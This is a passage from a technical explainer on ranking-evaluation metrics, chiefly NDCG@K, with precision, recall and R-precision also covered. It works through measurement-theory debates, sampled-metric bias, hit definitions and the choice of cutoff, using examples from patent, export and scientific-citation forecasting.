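| Places scored | What NDCG@K converges to | Does it consistently separate different rankers? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 1 for every ranker | Yes |
| A fixed share, such as the top fifth | Precision@K or recall@K, whichever is larger | Yes |
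| A growing number that is a shrinking share | The chance that an item at the very top is relevant | Not known |
| A fixed number, such as 10 | Nothing; it keeps fluctuating | No |

The result for a fixed K assumes that no item's outcome is certain in advance. Ten outcomes then decide NDCG@10 no matter how long the list is, so luck never averages out. Cao and colleagues' NDCG@20 for citation forecasts comes close to this case, and adding more papers to the list wouldn't make it more stable. The theorem concerns a single list getting longer. A test with a separate list for each of several thousand firms is much less affected by luck, because luck can average out across firms.

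Wang and colleagues also tested the scores on search-engine logs, using 40 queries with 5,000 documents each. Two trained rankers and a random one had almost the same full-list NDCG, although a magnified graph showed clear gaps between them. Scoring only the top fifth of the list separated them well. When the discount halved at every rank, the random ranker scored about as well as the trained ones.

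### Whether NDCG scores can be averaged at all

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) use measurement theory in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* to argue that NDCG isn't an *interval scale*, so evaluators shouldn't calculate means or standard deviations from it, or use significance tests that require equal intervals. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. An *ordinal scale*, such as the sweetness labels on sparkling wine, gives only an order.

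They call a statement *meaningful* if it stays true under every permissible change of scale. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities has the higher average temperature. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is permissible, including taking square roots. X's scores for P and Q, 1 and 0.220, then become 1 and 0.469, while Y's become 0.707 and 0.806. Y now has the higher mean, 0.756 against 0.735, although the four scores are still in the same order.

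They propose replacing each value with its position among all the values the measure could have taken. With yes-or-no outcomes, DCG@2 can be 0, 0.631, 1 or 1.631. These would become the evenly spaced values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Ferrante and colleagues also warn that averaging scores across topics is a problem when the topics have different numbers of relevant items. P's NDCG@10 can take only 11 values, because its one relevant class is either at one of the ten ranks or missing from the top ten. Q's can take 1,024. Even if the values were evenly spaced, one step would be a tenth of the range for P and about a thousandth for Q.

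In tests on several TREC collections, using NDCG and six other measures, switching to evenly spaced values changed about 25% of the decisions on which systems differed significantly. Some differences became significant and others stopped being significant. The tests don't show which set of decisions was correct.

*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) defends the existing measures. On this view, a ranking is a category rather than a quantity, and the measure assigns it a number for how useful it is to the reader. Usefulness, like money, can have a true zero and meaningful ratios. Prizes of £1,000, £600 and £100 are unevenly spaced, but it still makes sense to calculate a competitor's average winnings. Replacing the prizes with 3, 2 and 1 would discard information about their value.

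Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) that Moffat had misunderstood measurement theory and their idea of meaningfulness. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) continued the argument by defending reciprocal rank, another measure that Fuhr had said researchers shouldn't average.

An evaluator who follows Ferrante and colleagues would convert the scores to evenly spaced values before taking means, or keep the original scores and use medians and tests that rely only on the order of the scores. One who follows Moffat would choose a measure whose values reflect usefulness to the reader and average those values directly. Either evaluator could count the firms on which each forecaster wins, which requires no assumption about spacing. By that count, X and Y would tie at one firm each.

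Moffat's argument is convincing when the numbers have a justification, such as when the discounts are measured viewing probabilities and the DCG is an expected number of likes. It is weaker for NDCG with default settings. Wang and colleagues noted that the logarithmic discount had lacked a sound theoretical justification beyond its smooth decline, and their theorem supports it as a way to tell rankers apart, not as a measure of value to a reader. Averaging NDCG as a measure of usefulness also requires a reason to think that achieving half of P's ideal score, which involves one class, is as useful as achieving half of Q's, which involves ten.

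## Deciding what counts as a hit and which items compete

The battery maker's NDCG@10 of 0.689 depends on what counts as a hit and which classes are ranked. Here, one patent counted as entry, the forecaster ranked only classes that were new to the firm, and all 600 of those classes were eligible for the list.

### New items or any items

Suppose the battery maker also files patents during 2021 in 34 of the 43 classes it already holds. If these classes count as relevant, a *persistence forecast*, which repeats the firm's recent past, scores well. A list of ten old classes picked at random has an expected precision of 34/43, or 0.79. The expected NDCG@10 is also 0.79, because there are enough relevant classes to fill all ten places of the ideal list. This is higher than 0.689, even though the forecast includes none of the new classes that the firm enters.

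Items that also appeared in earlier periods should count as hits if the reader needs to know about them. A shop deciding what to stock cares about all of next month's purchases, including things its customers always buy. A rival watching for surprises already knows about the old items, so only new ones should count. A forecaster with both kinds of reader can score old and new items as two separate lists, so that easy hits on old items don't hide failures on new ones.

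In *Prediction in complex systems*, Vidmer, Zeng and colleagues (2015) scored only new items. They forecast which of 770 products each of 65 countries would start to export. Since most countries sell a little of almost everything, they needed a threshold for who counts as an exporter, and they used revealed comparative advantage (RCA):

RCA = product's share of the country's exports / product's share of world exports

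A country counts as an exporter of a product if its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in that product is at least 1. For each country, the researchers removed the products that already met this threshold, ranked the rest, and checked the top 20 against the products that met it a year later.

The average country gained about 17 products a year and had roughly 614 candidates, so a random list would have a precision of about 0.03. The best network method reached 0.11, four times the precision of a random list. On film-rental data from Netflix, similar methods had reached 80 times the precision of a random list.

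Vidmer and colleagues then found that simply ranking the candidates by their current RCA did better, with a precision of about 0.3. A product with an RCA of 0.98 needs only a tiny rise to become a "new" export, so many of the hits were probably products that the country already sold in quantity. A product that slips from 1.02 to 0.98 and recovers the next year also counts as new. Someone looking for new industries could require a product to stay well below the threshold for several years before treating it as a candidate.

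Liao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Countries' Fitness with Recommender Systems on the International Trade Network*, also removed existing exports and scored the top 20, but they used data on 192 countries and 786 products and looked five years ahead. Their precision isn't comparable with the one-year figures. Vidmer and colleagues found that precision rose with the horizon for every method they tried, because countries add more products in a longer period. Liao and colleagues checked exports only in the fifth year, so a product that a country began exporting in year two and dropped in year four counted as a miss.

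### Thresholds and categories

Counting one patent as entry can turn a single filing into four entries, as with Nanotek's graphene plate. A stricter rule would ignore such one-off filings. Suppose the battery maker filed thirty patents in capacitors, three in carbon materials, and one each in alloys and ceramics. If entry requires two patents, only capacitors and carbon materials are relevant, at ranks 1 and 4:

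NDCG@10 = (1 + 0.4307) / 1.6309 = 0.877

NDCG rises from 0.689 to 0.877 because the stricter rule drops the hit at rank 7 and the class the forecaster missed. Precision falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If the thirty patents had been in ceramics and only one in capacitors, NDCG would have fallen instead. Graded gains avoid a single threshold but require choosing the gain values.

Coarser categories usually raise the score. Suppose a statistician merges some of the patent classes into broader groups, all of them new to the firm, and gives each group the position of its best-ranked class. The forecast now starts like this:

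| Rank | Group | Entered in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacitors; cables and conductors | yes |
| 2 | Electric vehicle drives; power supply circuits | no |
| 3 | Carbon materials; ceramics | yes |
| 4 | Metal coating; alloys | yes |

The firm entered three groups and the forecaster found all three, so NDCG@10 is 1.931/2.131, or 0.906. Missing ceramics no longer lowers the score, because ceramics shares a group with carbon materials. Alloys now gets its position from metal coating, which was a wrong guess.

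Merging classes into broader groups also raises the scores expected by chance. If 600 classes become 60 groups and the firm enters four either way, a random list's expected precision rises from 0.007 to 0.067. An individual score can still fall. If capacitors, carbon materials and alloys were all in one group and ceramics stayed outside the top ten, the forecaster would have one hit out of two and an NDCG of 0.613.

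The right level of detail depends on what the reader can act on. A patent lawyer can prepare for "ceramics" but would find "materials" too vague. Broad groups also leave fewer new items to forecast, because a firm with patents in 43 classes is already active in many of the 60 groups.

Categories can also be too fine. Li, Accomazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting New Concept–Object Associations in Astronomy by Mining the Literature*, forecast which stars, galaxies and other objects would newly appear in papers about a given scientific concept. Each concept is an entity, and the objects are the items. The clustering program that produced the 9,999 concepts sometimes separated closely related ones, such as "Stellar Nucleosynthesis" and "Chemical Enrichment Models", so evidence about one didn't help forecasts for the other.

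To reduce this problem, the researchers blended each concept's forecasts with those of its 100 nearest neighbours. Blending reversed the order of two methods on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first correct object appears nearer the top of the list. Before blending, a method that copies from similar concepts scored 0.304, and matrix factorisation, which learns a numerical profile for every concept and object, scored 0.291. After blending, matrix factorisation scored 0.315 and the copying method scored 0.300.

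### Outcomes that someone has to judge

Patent offices record which classes a firm enters, but there is no official record of which research ideas came true. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, a test that uses a language model as the judge. A forecasting method receives the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a certain date and proposes up to five ranked ideas. The 52 topics and 12 monthly dates give 624 lists to score, each against papers from roughly the next four months.

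For each idea, a program finds the ten most similar later papers. GPT-4.1-mini then judges how well each paper matches the idea's problem, method and specific content, giving 0 to 3 points for each. A paper passes if its problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and its specific content score is at least 2. An idea counts as realised if a paper passes, but each paper can support only one idea per list.

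One forecast in an earlier run described an automated search for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations that get a model to ignore its safety training. A paper with seven predefined attacks passed. Another paper, about a system that discovers its own attack strategies, scored just as well on problem and method but failed because it got only 1 for specific content.

Broad ideas can profit from this procedure because more papers fit them. The best strategy in the test first condensed recent papers into a paragraph and then forecast from that paragraph. When GPT-4.1 used it, an average of 0.565 of the ten retrieved papers passed for each idea. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the average was 1.470. If papers passed independently, the chance of at least one match would be

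1 − (1 − 0.0565)¹⁰ = 0.44 for GPT-4.1, and 1 − (1 − 0.147)¹⁰ = 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The actual shares of ideas that earned credit were lower, 0.297 and 0.528, because passing papers cluster around the same ideas and each paper counts only once. The smaller model still had a large lead.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B's ideas were broader by having GPT-4.1-mini rate 832 forecasts without seeing any later papers. On a scale from 0 (very specific) to 12 (very general), GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.58 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.58. Of all the rated forecasts, 20.5% of the most specific group came true, compared with 40.6% of the most general. But the correlation was only 0.17, and the groups also differed in model, strategy and topic, so it's unclear how much of Qwen's lead came from breadth.

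Raising the required score for specific content from 2 to 3 cut Qwen2.5-7B's lead in hit rate only slightly, from 0.192 to 0.163. This doesn't settle the question either, because the judge scores how closely a paper fits the idea, and a paper can fit a vague idea perfectly. A better check would be to submit deliberately vague forecasts to the same judge and see how much credit they get.

Hit rates again look much better than precision. Qwen2.5-14B had a hit rate of 0.954, but only 55% of its five places earned credit.

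The hit rate also depends on the judge. One forecaster the researchers trained for the task had a hit rate of 0.545 under GPT-4.1-mini and 0.296 under Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable judgments for 72 of the 624 lists, which could explain up to 0.115 of the difference, and partial failures on other lists may have added to it. Human judges may not be a reliable standard. In an earlier study, agreement among eight annotators on whether a paper matched an idea was 0.135, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

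### Which items compete

A random order puts a single relevant item in the top ten 10% of the time when there are 100 candidates, but only 0.1% of the time when there are 10,000. To save computing time, researchers who test recommender systems often rank the relevant item against a random sample of perhaps 100 others instead of the whole catalogue.

Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that ranking relevant items against a random sample of irrelevant ones can reverse the order of two forecasters. Their example has 10,000 items and five users, each with one relevant item. A steady forecaster always puts the relevant item at rank 100. An uneven forecaster does very well for one user and badly for most of the others. The test ranks each relevant item against 99 randomly chosen irrelevant ones. On average, an item at true rank r gets a sample rank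 of 1 + 99 × (r − 1)/9,999.

| User | Steady: true rank | Steady: average sampled rank | Uneven: true rank | Uneven: average sampled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 212 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.0 | 743 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.0 | 5,342 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 | 1,548 | 16.3 |

The uneven forecaster has the higher NDCG without a cutoff on the full catalogue (0.208 against 0.150), but the steady forecaster has the higher score on the samples (0.724 against 0.460). Sampled recall@10 is even more misleading, because the steady forecaster gets a perfect 1 without ever ranking a relevant item in the true top ten.

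The reversal happens because sampling compresses the top hundred ranks into about two. An item at rank 2 and one at rank 50 therefore get almost the same score, although NDCG is supposed to reward the higher rank. With only one sampled competitor, every sensible ranking measure orders forecasters the same way as the area under the ROC curve, which gives no extra weight to the top ranks.

Drawing more random samples of the same size doesn't correct the error, which is a bias rather than noise. In a test on film ratings from 6,040 users, Krichene and Rendle compared three real recommenders using 100 sampled films. The recommender with the worst exact recall, NDCG and average precision came first on all three sampled measures, and the results hardly varied between samples.

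They proposed several corrections. The simplest estimates the true rank from the sampled rank before calculating the score:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m

Here n is the number of items in the catalogue and m is the number of sampled competitors. In the example above, a sampled rank of 1 stays at 1, but a sampled rank of 2 becomes 102, so only items that beat all 99 competitors count towards the top ten. The steady forecaster's expected recall@10 falls from 1 to 0.37, and the uneven forecaster's falls from 0.57 to 0.22. The true values are 0 and 0.20, so the correction brings both scores closer to the truth but still leaves the steady forecaster incorrectly ranked above the uneven one.

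More elaborate corrections give each sampled rank a value chosen to minimise the average error over all possible true ranks. One version also penalises values that would vary a lot between samples. In the film test, this version put two of the recommenders in the right order with fewer than 60 sampled films, while the uncorrected scores needed more than 1,000, about a third of the catalogue. The corrected scores vary more from sample to sample, so an evaluator should repeat the test with several samples. Krichene and Rendle's main advice is to avoid sampling.

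Sampling competitors by popularity, like sampling them uniformly, can change the order in which models rank. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) tested four neural recommenders on five datasets with 100 sampled items. On every dataset, both sampling methods ordered the recommenders differently from the full ranking.

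Others have tried to make item sampling more reliable, because some catalogues contain tens of millions of items. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) calls the issue "a major controversy" and argues for better estimators. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), a dissertation, acknowledges that item samples are usually too coarse to recover scores for a small K. It also considers sampling users instead of items. Ranking the full catalogue for, say, 5,000 randomly chosen users gives an unbiased estimate of the mean score for all users.

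Another defence of sampling is that the full test may itself be wrong. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system gets no credit for recommending an item the user would have liked if that item isn't in the test data. People mostly rate films they have come across, so the missing items aren't a random selection, and ranking against only a sample of competitors might partly offset this bias.

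Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested this idea on 97 versions of recommendation models in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked the models by NDCG on ordinary film ratings, then ranked them again using a survey in which 51 users said how much they wanted to see each film in a large pool. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

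For the top ten films in the survey, the best result with a popularity-weighted sample of 1,000 competitors was 0.29, compared with 0.26 for the full catalogue under the same settings. For the top 100, the full catalogue did best, with 0.43. Changing the rule for which films counted as relevant made little difference. With a ten-film list and the full catalogue, agreement with the survey's top ten was 0.21 whether a film needed three or four stars to count, and 0.22 with graded ratings.

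Parajuli and colleagues conclude that no design is best everywhere. Even a τ of 0.43 means that only about seven in ten pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. Two versions of the BiasedSVD model ranked near the top in the survey, but 38th and 40th in the ordinary test that best matched it.

The battery maker's forecaster has no reason to sample, because the patent records are complete and ranking 600 classes takes very little computing.

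### Which entities get a score

An evaluator also has to decide which lists to include. Li, Accomazzi and colleagues scored a concept only if papers had linked it to at least ten objects before the forecast date and to at least one new object afterwards. This left 7,200 to 7,700 of the 9,999 concepts, depending on the year. The headline results also excluded concepts about statistics, simulation and instruments, partly because a telescope's new objects depend mainly on its observing schedule.

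For each remaining concept, the methods ranked those of the 100,560 objects that were not yet linked to it. Matrix factorisation had an average NDCG@100 of 0.144, compared with 0.123 for the best method that copies from similar concepts and 0.001 for a random order.

A forecaster can apply the ten-association rule on the forecast date, so users can tell which concepts the score covers, but nobody knows then which concepts will gain a new object. Leaving out the concepts that don't, like leaving out idle firms, can make the lists look more useful than they are. Suppose a forecaster makes lists for 1,000 firms, and the 600 that enter a new class have a mean precision@10 of 0.10. The other 400 lists score zero, so the mean for all the lists a client would have to read is 0.06.

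Filters on past activity can remove most of the entities. In the bachelor's thesis *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) tested 11 recommendation algorithms on five datasets, first with all users and then only with users who had at least 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 interactions.

| Dataset | Users kept at 5 | Users kept at 20 | Interactions kept at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | 75% | 35% | 83% |
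| MovieLens (films) | 50% | 15% | 61% |
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 7% | 60% |
| Amazon toys | 25% | 7% | 61% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 14% | 2% | 27% |

The losses would be smaller in the original data. Before filtering, Winter dropped ratings below 4 and cut the datasets to 3 million interactions, which reduced the MovieLens average from 102 to 11 interactions per user. In an earlier study that Winter cites, a minimum of 20 interactions removed up to 42% of MovieLens users rather than 85%.

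Filtering out less active users also makes the task easier, because the remaining users have more relevant items on average. Winter used a fifth of each user's interactions for testing, so a user with 100 interactions has 20 relevant items and a user with five has one. If both have N candidates, a random list has an expected NDCG@10 of 20/N for the more active user and 4.54/N for the other. Winter's random recommender scored 850% higher with a minimum of 100 interactions than with no filter, an increase that can't reflect better ranking, although both scores were tiny.

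The effect on real algorithms varied widely. With a minimum of 100, NDCG@10 rose by 96% for one form of matrix factorisation and by 70% for a method based on similar users, but fell by 80% for DiffRec, a neural model. A filter can therefore change which method scores best as well as the scores themselves.

Winter also trained the algorithms on filtered data and tested them on unfiltered data. The method that copies from similar users had ranked first throughout three of the datasets when both training and testing used filtered data, but in the new test it came sixth or lower in 12 of 25 comparisons. However, besides bringing back the less active users, Winter had to build separate test sets, and one algorithm's average score was almost 14 times higher on them. A cleaner comparison would train each algorithm once on all users, then average the same scores with and without the less active ones.

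## Choosing the cutoff K

The battery maker's list has an NDCG@1 of 1, an NDCG@3 of 0.469 and an NDCG@10 of 0.689. Changing K can also change which of two forecasters scores higher, so a comparison at one cutoff may not hold for a reader who looks at more or fewer items.

### How the scores change as K grows

Recall@K can't fall as K grows, because extra places can add hits but can't remove any, and the number of relevant items stays the same. NDCG@K can fall, because the ideal DCG also grows until K reaches the number of relevant items. Up to that point, with yes-or-no outcomes, a miss in the next place lowers the score unless it is already 0, and a hit raises it unless it is already 1. Beyond that point the ideal DCG stays fixed, so a miss leaves NDCG@K unchanged and a hit raises it.

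Suppose a firm enters four classes. Forecaster A has one hit, at rank 1. Forecaster B has all four, at ranks 3, 5, 6 and 8.

| K | Ideal DCG@K | A's NDCG@K | B's NDCG@K | A's recall@K | B's recall@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.131 | 0.469 | 0.235 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.562 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.562 | 0.390 | 0.346 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.562 | 0.390 | 0.485 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
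| 10 | 2.562 | 0.390 | 0.608 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A's NDCG falls until K = 4 and then stays at 0.390. B's dips at K = 4 because rank 4 is a miss, then rises with each later hit. A has the higher NDCG up to K = 5, and B does from K = 6. B is ahead on recall from K = 5, so at that cutoff the better forecast depends on the metric.

When K is no larger than the number of relevant items, NDCG@K is a weighted precision, the share of the top K places that are hits, with earlier places counting more. When K is larger, NDCG@K behaves more like recall, because increasing K further changes the score only if it adds hits. An average over many firms mixes the two, since K = 10 may be smaller than one firm's number of relevant classes and much larger than another's.

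With graded outcomes, NDCG can fall as K increases even when the added item is a hit. Suppose two items have a grade of 3, and the forecast ranks one of them first and an item with a grade of 1 second. With linear gain, NDCG falls from 1 at K = 1 to 0.74 at K = 2, because the ideal list has the other grade-3 item at rank 2.

Some published versions of recall can also fall as K grows. *Dynamic Poisson Factorization* (Charlin, Ranganath and colleagues, 2015) forecasts which films people will watch and which scientific papers they will open. Its version of recall divides the number of hits by K or by the number of relevant items, whichever is smaller. Under that formula, A's recall falls from 1 at K = 1 to 0.33 at K = 3 and 0.25 at K = 4.

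### One patent forecast at four cutoffs

Zou and colleagues report scores at K = 10, 20, 30 and 40 in their study of Chinese companies' patents. They trained their model, EDGPAT, on patents from 2010 to 2016, tuned it on 2017 and tested it on 2018. The physics data has 6,146 patent codes. A code that a company had used before counts as relevant if the company used it again. Because the study dates from 2023, its table is more useful for illustrating the scores than for judging how well anyone can forecast patents now.

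In this table, each cell gives NDCG@K and then recall@K for the physics data.

| Method | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalTOP | 0.1764 / 0.1258 | 0.1686 / 0.1482 | 0.1688 / 0.1646 | 0.1699 / 0.1760 |
| DGSR | 0.1900 / 0.1428 | 0.1956 / 0.1872 | 0.1979 / 0.2104 | 0.1997 / 0.2239 |
| TGAT | 0.1872 / 0.1359 | 0.1899 / 0.1870 | 0.1974 / 0.2240 | 0.2038 / 0.2524 |
| EDGPAT | 0.1968 / 0.1634 | 0.2067 / 0.2177 | 0.2131 / 0.2501 | 0.2190 / 0.2739 |

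PersonalTOP lists the codes each company has used most often, so it is close to a persistence forecast. Between K = 10 and K = 20, its NDCG falls from 0.1764 to 0.1686 while its recall rises from 0.1258 to 0.1482. Three of the other ten methods in the study also have a lower NDCG at 20 than at 10, and none has a lower recall.

The average NDCG can fall between those cutoffs only if some companies used more than ten codes in 2018, because the ideal list for any other company is already complete at K = 10. Many companies probably used more than ten, since the data contains about 11 patents per company per year and one patent can have several codes. PersonalTOP may have a further problem, because if a company has only twelve past codes, it has none left to rank in places 13 to 20.

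DGSR and TGAT are neural methods that learn from the changing network of companies and codes. DGSR has the higher NDCG at K = 10 (0.1900 to 0.1872), but TGAT is higher at K = 40 (0.2038 to 0.1997). TGAT moves ahead sooner on recall, by K = 30, because its extra hits further down the list count fully toward recall. The study gives no margins of error, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance, but the recall gap at K = 40 is much larger, at nearly 0.03.

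The cutoff also affects how important each part of a model appears. Zou and colleagues removed parts of EDGPAT one at a time to measure their contributions. The part that passes information between companies and patent codes was important at K = 10 and 20, while the part that uses the hierarchy of codes was more important at K = 30 and 40, perhaps because it helps to find less obvious codes related to the familiar ones. A developer who looked only at K = 10 might underrate the part that uses the hierarchy.

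### How far the reader will go

The main K should usually match the number of items the reader can act on. That means K = 5 for the patent lawyer who has time to study five classes. Charlin and colleagues used K = 50 for recall, which they called a reasonable number of items to present to a user.

One cutoff may not be enough when readers differ in how many candidates they can check. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of scientific discoveries by precision at 50 and at 250. In one task, the forecaster used papers from 1996 to 2000 to rank 12,619 materials by how likely researchers were to link them with thermoelectricity, the direct conversion of heat into electricity. By 2018, papers had linked 828 of them with it, a base rate of 6.6%. Precision@50 was meant to measure the forecaster's most confident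 picks, and precision@250 was meant to measure how well it found a wider range of candidates.

The original forecast ranked materials by how closely the literature connected them to the concept of thermoelectricity. The researchers then tried moving up materials that were also similar to known thermoelectric ones. These are the averages over ten runs in one setting:

| | Precision@50 | Precision@250 | Hits at ranks 1 to 50 | Hits at ranks 51 to 250 |
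|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 79.0% | 50.5% | 39.5 | 86.8 |
| New order | 76.2% | 53.6% | 38.1 | 95.8 |

The new order lost 1.4 hits in the top 50 and gained 9 in the next 200 places. The original order is therefore better for a laboratory that can test 50 materials, and the new one is better for a laboratory that can test 250. A stronger reordering did no better at 250, again reaching 53.6%, and did much worse at 50, reaching 69.4%.

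Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three ways of sampling the literature and with a second task, forecasting which of 3,118 drugs would enter COVID-19 trials. The milder reordering raised precision@250 in all six settings, but precision@50 in only four.

If the forecaster knows how far down the list different readers go, one score can cover all of them. Suppose half the readers of the lists by A and B study the first five classes and half study the first ten. A relevant class at ranks 1 to 5 counts as 1 because every reader sees it, and one at ranks 6 to 10 counts as 0.5 because half of them do. Readers then find an average of one relevant class on A's list and three on B's. This score is a DCG in which the discount at each rank is the probability that a reader views it, as in the derivation by Jeunen and colleagues.

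### How many items are relevant

A cutoff far above the usual number of relevant items limits precision, and one far below it limits recall. For example, a company that uses 40 codes can have a recall@10 of at most 0.25. Vidmer and colleagues' cutoff of 20 suited their export forecasts in this respect, because the average country gained about 17 products.

Another option is to let the cutoff vary by entity. *R-precision* is precision at a K equal to the entity's number of relevant items. The battery maker entered four classes and the forecaster's top four include two of them, so the R-precision is 0.50. At this cutoff, precision and recall are equal and a perfect list always scores 1. But nobody knows the number of relevant items on the forecast date, so a reader can't use R-precision to decide how many items to check. Another drawback is that an entity with one relevant item scores 0 unless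 that item is at rank 1.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports R-precision alongside NDCG@1000. The benchmark uses about 98,000 AI papers to test several kinds of forecast. In one task, the forecaster sees who wrote a new paper and ranks earlier papers by how likely they are to be among its influential references, the ones most central to its contribution. Each new paper has one to ten influential references, with a median of two in the test data.

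A cutoff of 1,000 is very long for two relevant items. It could suit a first filter that passes its results to another program, but few people would read that far. It also makes a low score hard to interpret. The best NDCG@1000 on this task was 0.15. For a paper with two influential references, a list with both of them around rank 300 would have

NDCG@1000 = 2 × 0.1215 / 1.6309 = 0.149

A forecaster that did this for every paper would have perfect recall@1000 but an R-precision of 0. A forecaster that produced a perfect list for 15% of papers and found nothing for the rest would also have an NDCG@1000 of 0.15, but its R-precision would be 0.15. The two methods with an NDCG@1000 of 0.15 in the test had R-precisions of 0.06 and 0.07, so they placed some references at the very top, but much of their NDCG probably came from references further down.

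Methods that score the same at the shorter cutoff can differ at the longer one. On this task, a simple method that ranks papers by how often the authors cited them before had an R-precision of 0.05, the same as a method that learns to match papers by their text. But the text-matching method had an NDCG@1000 of 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the simple method. It therefore seems better at finding references beyond the first few places, which would help someone who wanted a long reading list.

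The two scores mostly ranked the methods in the same order. One exception came from the task of predicting which earlier papers later research would cite together with a given paper. A method based on reference similarity had a higher NDCG@1000 than an agent built on GPT-5 (0.30 against 0.29), but a lower R-precision (0.16 against 0.17). These differences are within the margins of error, so they don't establish that the cutoff changed the winner.

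### How stable the result is

Short cutoffs leave many entities with a score of zero. EDGPAT had no hits for 42% of companies at K = 10 and 28% at K = 40. The problem is worse when there are many candidates. Charlin and colleagues found that models often placed none of a user's items in the top K of a large catalogue. In a test with 75,000 scientific papers, their best model had a recall@50 of only 0.035.

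They therefore added scores that cover the whole list, including NDCG without a cutoff. This changed the order of two methods in their test on films. A method that tracks trends over time had a recall@50 of 0.148, against 0.145 for a method that ignores dates. On whole-list NDCG, the method that ignores dates was ahead by 0.280 to 0.277. (The printed formula leaves out the division by the ideal, so these scores may not be normalised.)

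Removing the cutoff also hides large differences near the top. In the same test, the best model had a recall@50 of 0.170 and the worst had 0.065, but their whole-list scores were 0.294 and 0.268. The gap shrinks on any very long list because the logarithmic discount falls so slowly.

Cutoffs of 50 to 100 are a possible compromise. Valcarce, Bellogín and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness and Discriminative Power of Information Retrieval Metrics*, compared cutoffs from 5 to 100 using 21 recommendation methods and ratings of films, books and beers. They repeatedly deleted random ratings from the test data, eventually keeping only 5%, and checked whether the methods stayed in the same order. In a second test, they deleted ratings of the most popular items. The order was more stable at deeper cutoffs in both tests.

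They then measured *discriminative power*, which is how well a score separates methods. For each pair of methods, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Lower p-values mean that the score separates the methods more clearly. Cutoffs above 50 consistently did better than lower ones. At K = 100, NDCG separated the methods best on films and books, and precision did best on beers.

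The choice of K had little effect on the order of the methods. Kendall's τ between the orders by NDCG@5 and NDCG@100 on films was 0.90, so about 10 of the 210 pairs of methods changed places. The lowest τ was 0.76, or about 25 pairs, for precision and recall at the same two cutoffs. Valcarce and colleagues recommend a deep cutoff, such as 100, unless there is a strong reason to use a shallow one.

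This is only indirect evidence about forecasts. The researchers split each user's ratings at random, so a model could train on ratings made after the ones it had to predict. They left date-based splits for later work. Their 21 methods also included a random ranking and a list of popular items, which are easy to tell apart from good methods at any cutoff. Close competitors such as DGSR and TGAT are more likely to swap ranks when K changes.

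Wu and colleagues do use a forecast date, and their results also varied more at the shorter cutoff. Before the outcomes are known, their method has to decide how much of the literature to sample. Its choice scored at most 3.2 percentage points below the best choice in hindsight at K = 250, but up to 14.6 points below at K = 50. Part of that gap may be luck, because the best choice in hindsight is the highest of several hundred results, and luck affects the highest result more when each score depends on only 50 items.

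The best amount of sampling could also depend on K. In one of the materials settings, sampling 80,000 paths through the literature gave the best precision@50, and sampling 340,000 gave the best precision@250. A developer should therefore check any tuning at the cutoff readers will use, even if scores at a deeper cutoff are less noisy.

For a single list, a simple calculation gives an idea of how much luck affects precision. If each place had an independent 50% chance of being a hit, the standard deviation of precision would be

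√(0.5 × 0.5 / K)

This is 7.1 percentage points at K = 50 and 3.2 at K = 250. Wu and colleagues publish much smaller margins, from 0.4 to 1.6 points, for the two orders in the table above. These margins come from ten training runs scored against the same discoveries, so they reflect randomness in training and not luck in which discoveries researchers happened to make.

A stable score may still measure the wrong thing. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) tested how often different scores were higher for the right one of two lists of search results. Accuracy rose at first as K increased, then levelled out and fell, which surprised the author. The decline began at K = 8 with a base-2 logarithmic discount, and at K = 5 with a base-5 logarithm, which reduces credit for lower-ranked results more gently. When credit was divided by the rank or its square, accuracy did not decline up to K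 = 10.

One explanation is that lists become more alike as the score includes more of their later results. The original and reordered lists for the battery maker are an extreme case, with precision@5 of 0.40 and 0 but the same precision@10. Steep discounts avoid this problem because later places hardly count.

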